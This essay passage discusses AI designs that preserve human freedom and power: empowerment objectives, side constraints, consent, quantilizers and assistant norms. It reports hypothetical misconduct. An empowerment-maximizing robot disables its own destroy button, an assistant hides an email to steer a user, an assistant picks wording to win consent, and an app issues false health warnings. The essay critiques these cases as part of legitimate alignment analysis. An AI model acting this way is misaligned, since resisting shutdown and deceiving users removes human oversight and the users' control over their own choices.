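Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that addresses several of these problems at once. They measure power by the goals a person could attain, an idea that *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also uses. A goal here is any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what the robot itself will do. The person's power is then

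I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum running over all possible goals

Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits, as with the doors, and someone with four such goals has 2 bits. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of eight goals has 1 bit, because 8 × 0.5² = 2 and log₂ 2 = 1.

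The formula penalizes mistakes, so the robot may shorten a menu. Suppose each option on a menu of k serves a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with the noisily rational probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Power is then highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3, that is 19 options. Ten options give 2.25 bits of power and fifty give 2.08, so the robot would rather show such a person ten hotels than fifty. Shortening the list is a sensible response to choice overload, but it is what annoyed Maya. The robot would need to know that she makes no mistakes with the long list.

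To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), with the sum running over people

The number ξ sets how strongly the objective favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total falls to 0.91, although they still have 6 bits between them. No further gain for the person with 5 bits could raise the total to 1. A robot with this objective would therefore have a strong reason not to restrict a bystander's choices.

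With ξ = 4, this protection is so strong that taking away one person's last bit of power, a single yes-or-no choice, would outweigh any increase in power for fifteen others who also started with one bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their conditions may seem extreme, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

The full objective also combines power over time and across uncertain futures. The robot maximizes it only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always, in case the measure has missed something important. Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several simple models:

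- It asks people to confirm their orders. In one model, where people err 10% of the time and each step of delay costs 1%, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys.
- It makes binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.
- It usually lets people pause it, unless they would do so too often or they depend heavily on its help.
- It usually disables a button that would destroy it, since people would lose its help for good.

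The first of these partly answers the objection about commitments. A robot that never let the house-hunter sign would make both houses unattainable, which would lower her power. A robot with this objective would still have some reason to delay an irreversible step, but not to block it forever.

The last is worrying, because people may want to destroy a robot for good reasons that its model of the world leaves out. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when doing so helped those people reach their goals. They think it is unclear whether this would be undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased human power. Someone who shares Daniel's dislike of manipulation would disagree.

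All of this is theory so far. The behaviours in the list are proved only for toy models, and the prediction about false beliefs is a conjecture. The objective also treats being able to reach more goals as a benefit for everyone, including people who hate choosing. It has no term for the strain of resisting cake, so optimizing it would put the cake back on the menu for someone who had asked to have it removed.

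### Waiting until the goal is clear

A more modest proposal is to keep alternatives available until it is clear what the person wants. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that this can work better than training a language model on one fixed set of priorities. Suppose a chatbot can give a full answer or a short one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full answer scores 0.9 for detail and 0.3 for brevity, and the short one scores 0.4 for detail and 0.9 for brevity. Half the users give detail 70% of the weight, and the other half give brevity 70%.

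| | Users who prefer detail | Users who prefer brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Short answer | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If developers train the chatbot hard on the first group's weights, it will give nearly everyone the full answer, for an average of 0.60. A system that kept both answers available and chose after learning each user's weights would average about 0.74. Gans calls the loss from early commitment a "capability tax". The theorem holds only if the two groups favour different answers and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

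The theorem compares the trained chatbot with an ideal system that learns each user's weights without any time or effort and always finds the best answer. Real systems have to ask or guess, and producing several candidate answers takes time. If everyone has the same stable priorities, building those priorities into the chatbot improves its answers and avoids that delay.

Gans also considers tools that give people a prediction and leave the decision to them. Detailed probabilities suit users with many different priorities, but only if they can use the detail. He cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Suppose a detailed forecast is worth 10 points to a user and takes 1 bit of attention, while a simpler one with priorities built in is worth 9 and takes half a bit. The simpler forecast is better if each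 bit of attention used subtracts more than 2 points. Developers may be able to avoid this trade-off by training the detailed model and showing its results in a simpler form, such as a few levels of risk.

A system that commits late keeps options open only as insurance, like Omar's second flask. Once it knows the user's weights, it makes the choice itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their robot could similarly start by giving every possible goal equal weight, then shift the weight towards the goals a person seems to have, at a speed the designers choose. Slower learning would keep Maya's other forty hotels on the list for longer, but only until the robot was sure she would never book them.

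## Limiting what a helper may do

A robot that maximizes Maya's power to reach her goals still decides how long her list of hotels will be. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected to this kind of help, because they wanted fundamental choices and not choices within a scheme that an AI had dreamed up. The objection goes like this:

1. Maya doesn't want another agent to optimize her life.
2. Optimizing means selecting actions so that the future ranks high on some measure.
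3. A system that maximizes Maya's freedom selects its actions so that her future ranks high on a measure of freedom.
4. So the system optimizes her life, which is what she didn't want.

The first premise is ambiguous. If Maya objects to anyone improving any part of her life by any measure, the conclusion follows, but she must also object to an architect who adds a lift to a station so that she can reach the platform with her luggage. If she objects only to an agent that selects what she does or how her life turns out, the conclusion doesn't follow, since the architect affects which places she can reach but leaves her to choose among them.

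The system's aim isn't contradictory even if Maya dislikes all steering. Suppose the system determines a share s of how her life turns out. Its help is worth 10s points to her, and her dislike of being steered subtracts 12.5s² points. Her total, 10s − 12.5s², is highest when s is 0.4, so a system that maximized it would leave most of the outcome to her. The more she disliked steering, the closer the best share would be to 0.

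In practice, the danger is that the system will mismeasure her dislike of steering. If it underestimates that dislike by half, it will set s to 0.8, and the 8 points she loses to steering will cancel the 8 points she gains from help. The objection therefore shows only that the system needs the right target. Since that target may be hard to measure, there is good reason to limit what a helper may do as well as to improve what it maximizes.

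### Promoting freedom and respecting it

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, whereas respecting it means not violating it oneself, even when a violation would lead to more of it overall. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights call for respect, as side constraints that hold whatever an agent's goal is. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes a similar division within morality, between promoting others' welfare and recognizing people's authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently.

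The two can conflict when a helper could steer someone covertly now to give them more options later. Suppose an assistant sorts email for Daniel, who has been offered a job and a place on a training course and has to answer both by Friday. The assistant predicts that he will take the job, which would leave him with two possible careers in five years (1 bit), whereas the course would leave him with eight (3 bits). If it hides the job offer until Saturday, he will take the course. A system that maximizes his later options will therefore hide the offer, unless it has a side constraint against deception.

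Rights can also be treated as goals, as Sen argued in *Rights as Goals* (1985). Violating a right is then a bad result in itself, which a helper can weigh against other results. Gotoh explores how Sen's "coherent goal-rights system" might balance rights against social goals and against one another. If deceiving Daniel counts as a loss of 3 bits and hiding the email would gain only 2, the assistant will deliver the email.

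This approach is more flexible than a strict constraint. For example, it would let the assistant open a private letter to prevent a murder. But suppose one lie today would keep Daniel away from an employer who would deceive him five times. A system that penalizes only the total number of deceptions will tell the lie, however heavily it weights deception, because lying results in one deception instead of five.

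*Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* defends promoting autonomy, which means giving people the final say over their own lives. For example, a young man may leave a traditional community however much everyone else wants him to stay. But the essay also concludes that someone who values autonomy should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, because five people then get the future they want instead of one. Any rule against pushing him needs a separate justification, such as the good effects of having the rule. The essay is right that valuing freedom doesn't by itself limit how a helper may pursue it.

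An engineer can still write such a limit as a goal. *Deontology for Consequentialists* describes a "consequentialist doppelganger", which turns a rule-based theory into the goal of producing the world that would result from following its rules. Daniel's assistant could rank every plan in which it deceives him today below every plan in which it doesn't. It would then behave as if it had a side constraint. In practice, it matters whether the assistant counts only its own deceptions now or everyone's at all times.

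The constraint has little downside for Daniel. The assistant can show him both emails and explain its forecast, and if he still takes the job, he has turned down the extra options knowingly.

### Acting only with consent

One researcher suggested on an online forum that a system should act only with informed consent, rather than measure autonomy and maximize it. The person would have to want the plan and understand its consequences, including how likely they are.

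Medicine already limits what a helper may do by requiring informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement lets a patient, who is not an expert, veto some treatments even against the judgment of many expert physicians. The arguments for the requirement include trust, protection and freedom from domination as well as autonomy. Lillehammer's *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case* explains how people's capacity to govern themselves can support a limit on what others may do to them.

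A consent rule protects Ben best, because nobody may book a hotel for him without his agreement. It protects the other travellers only if a website also needs permission to shorten Maya's list, keep searching for Elena and forecast Daniel's booking. But frequent requests would be tiring, and people might stop reading them, as most of Treiman and colleagues' participants did when they agreed to train an AI.

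*Consent across power differentials* raises a more serious problem. A helper with enough power over someone can manipulate any sign of consent, even by accident. For example, an experienced babysitter knows what a child will say they want in different situations, and has to choose one of those situations. Suppose an assistant has ten ways to word a request, and each has an independent 30% chance of getting a yes from Daniel. There is a 97% chance that at least one wording would get a yes, and an assistant that can predict his answers can pick that one.

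Engineers could reduce this problem by setting the wording and timing before the system makes any forecast. According to the essay, people also need recourse and room to change their minds, and the only true solution may be to reduce differences in power as much as possible.

### Stable rules

Yudkowsky proposes improving the rules people live under, which avoids asking each person for permission. He compares this to the legal practice of following earlier decisions, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around. Gravity is also predictable and doesn't adapt to individuals, so people learn how it works instead of praying that their aeroplanes won't fall. One commenter wanted welfare to work the same way, with fixed amounts paid on fixed conditions and no official deciding what would improve each recipient.

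Stable rules protect Ruth, because a flat gift doesn't shrink when she works harder. They also protect Daniel from treatment based on personal forecasts, and they can leave Ben and Elena to make their own bookings. They don't protect Maya, because "show everyone ten hotels" is also a stable rule.

General rules limit how precisely an AI can steer people, even if it forecasts how they would behave under different rules and chooses the rules accordingly. Suppose it decides whether to adopt each of ten rules for a million people, each of whom will either move house or stay. It has 1,024 sets of rules to choose from, so it can bring about at most 1,024 patterns of moving and staying. If it could treat each person differently, it might be able to bring about any of the 2^1,000,000 possible patterns.

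Keeping the rules understandable is harder. One commenter worried that good rules would be so complex that they would effectively require intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is also complex, but people can predict it because people reason in similar ways. He admits that modern legal systems fail his own test, since nobody can know all the regulations. A predictable system can also keep repeating its mistakes. Announcing changes well in advance would let a rule-maker correct errors while still allowing people to plan.

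### Sampling from good actions

A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the method. A 10% quantilizer for booking travel might work like this:

1. Take the plans that human travel agents would make, weighted by how often they make them.
2. Rank the plans by expected score.
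3. Pick one at random from the top 10%.

Only a tenth of the original distribution remains, so each surviving plan becomes ten times as likely. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 does serious damage that the score doesn't measure. Even if every such plan is in the top 10%, the quantilizer will pick one only 1% of the time. If one of them had the highest score, a maximizer would pick it every time. Taylor shows that the expected harm from a 10% quantilizer is at most ten times that from the original distribution, and at most a hundred times for a 1% quantilizer.

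*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. But ranking the apples first and picking only from the top ones can raise the chance of getting the rotten one. If there are 100 apples and the rotten one is among the ten that look best, picking at random from those ten increases that chance from 1% to 10%.

The method therefore works well only if people rarely do what the score fails to penalize. *When to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption is doubtful for the four travellers, because human agents often shorten lists and press customers to book. If 30% of human plans included a countdown clock, the top 10% could consist entirely of such plans.

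Elena also gains little, because the top 10% of fifty hotels is the best five, and she asked only for a clean room near the station. Ruth gains more, because human helpers rarely top up someone's earnings to the exact dollar. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition weakens the guarantee, because five successive picks from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely.

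*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores systems that don't use a utility function at all.

### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people they affect. When someone must choose between options they can't easily compare, a good assistant should help them make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best, rather than "try to optimize that person's life". It should also let their values develop without manipulating them.

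Norms could protect all four travellers, because a norm can cover anything that matters, such as "Tell customers when you shorten a list" or "Stop searching when you have found what they asked for". Whether they do depends on the negotiations. All four are planning trips, and a score for hotels alone would miss what each of them wants. Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning among the narrow tasks where a single score may be adequate, because people can usually weigh one value against another. Negotiators might also overlook an uncommon wish, such as Daniel's dislike of being predicted.

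Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train assistants on judgments about standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. But training an assistant to maximize those judgments can bring back the problems of reward models. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises the concern that when a system has both a goal and norm-like motives, the goal will eventually override those motives. For example, a website that may not use countdown clocks could send Daniel daily emails about how fast the rooms are selling. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges such concerns but still predicts that much of AI safety will depend on systems that refuse certain actions, rather than systems that share people's long-term aims.

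### People who would rather not choose

Elena doesn't care who picks her room. Making her compare fifty hotels because choosing is supposed to be good for her would be paternalism too. She could instead delegate the decision and keep the power to take it back. For example, she could tell her agent to book any clean room near the station for every trip, notify her each time and let her cancel for free.

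The right to take a decision back does little good if using it is difficult. Suppose changing the arrangement would take Elena 3 points of effort. A helper that could predict when she would change it could let its service get up to 3 points worse without her leaving. She may also forget how to plan a trip, which would make her more dependent on the helper. A good arrangement therefore has to keep the effort of leaving low.

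One way to judge such arrangements is a standard that the economist Robert Sugden proposed in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), which doesn't assume people have coherent preferences. It measures how much opportunity people have to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they choose.

People's preferences can be arbitrary. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely and others played people an annoying noise. Participants considered whether to hear it again for a payment based on the first three digits of their social security number, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than those below it.

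Sugden's main example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. When Joe is unhappy, he would rather have the ticket than £11, and when he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket. Suppose he is unhappy now and equally likely to be happy or unhappy later. If he is free to buy and sell, he will buy the ticket, and half the time he will sell it back at a loss of £2. Sugden assigns these values to three possible arrangements:

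| Arrangement | By Joe's preferences when unhappy | By Joe's preferences when happy |
|---|---|---|
| Joe may buy and sell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joe may buy but not sell | 2 | −2 |
| Joe may not buy | 0 | 0 |

However we weight the two moods, one of the restrictions scores higher than full freedom. A helper that maximized the satisfaction of Joe's preferences would therefore take away an option. Sugden replies that Joe is one continuing person, who wanted to buy when he bought and to sell when he sold. Joe can accept that he lost £2 and still value having been free to do both.

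This is a persuasive defence of letting people change their minds, but it doesn't protect every kind of freedom. Under Sugden's rule, an extra option has value only if the person might come to prefer it. Maya's forty extra hotels add nothing if the best hotel would suit her better however her tastes changed. The rule doesn't protect Daniel from pressure either, since a countdown clock leaves his options unchanged. Sugden describes buying a chilled sweet drink that he wouldn't have bought if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. He values the opportunity to buy it anyway, but someone else could value the opportunity and still resent the display.

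Revocable delegation fits the criterion well, because Elena can still make any booking herself. Binding delegation fits badly, because Sugden's formal analysis in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's own future opportunities. He accepts that some people want such restrictions, for example to resist addictive products, but considers these cases exceptional.

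A gambler who asks an assistant to block betting sites gets no help from a block she can lift the moment she wants to bet. A 24-hour delay on lifting the block, which she sets in advance, would give the urge time to pass without permanently taking the decision away from her.

### When limits cost lives

Refusing to optimize can lead to illness or death, and whether refusal makes sense depends on what the system would be optimizing. An AI can search as hard as possible for a cancer drug without steering anyone's decision to take it, so the wish not to be optimized gives no reason to hold back the research. Yudkowsky's remark that he wouldn't care who cured cancer applies to this case.

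The conflict is harder to avoid when saving lives means changing what people do. Suppose honest reminders from a health app would prevent 40 deaths a year among heart patients, and adding false warnings would prevent 50. Banning deception would then mean ten more deaths a year, and those ten people would lose all their future choices too. The app's designers could reply that patients who discovered the lies would ignore genuine warnings. If that caused more than ten deaths, deception would fail even as a way to save lives. If it didn't, the ban's defenders would have to argue that patients' control over their own treatment justifies the additional deaths.

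The case for intervening is strongest when the person can't decide. An unconscious patient may need surgery immediately, and the surgeon may have no reason to think the patient would refuse. The case is also strong when other people would suffer the harm, because a person's authority over their own life doesn't extend to the lives of others. It is weakest when an informed adult refuses treatment that would affect only them, a decision that the patient's veto protects.

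People can also authorize a helper in advance to overrule what they say later. Someone with diabetes could tell an assistant to call an ambulance if her blood sugar falls dangerously low, even if she is confused by then and tells it not to.

Nozick left open whether side constraints still apply when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe. A designer who allows an exception for catastrophes must decide who may declare one. If the helper can do it alone, a mistaken forecast could remove the limit. Requiring approval from someone outside the system would guard against this, but in a real emergency people could die during the delay.
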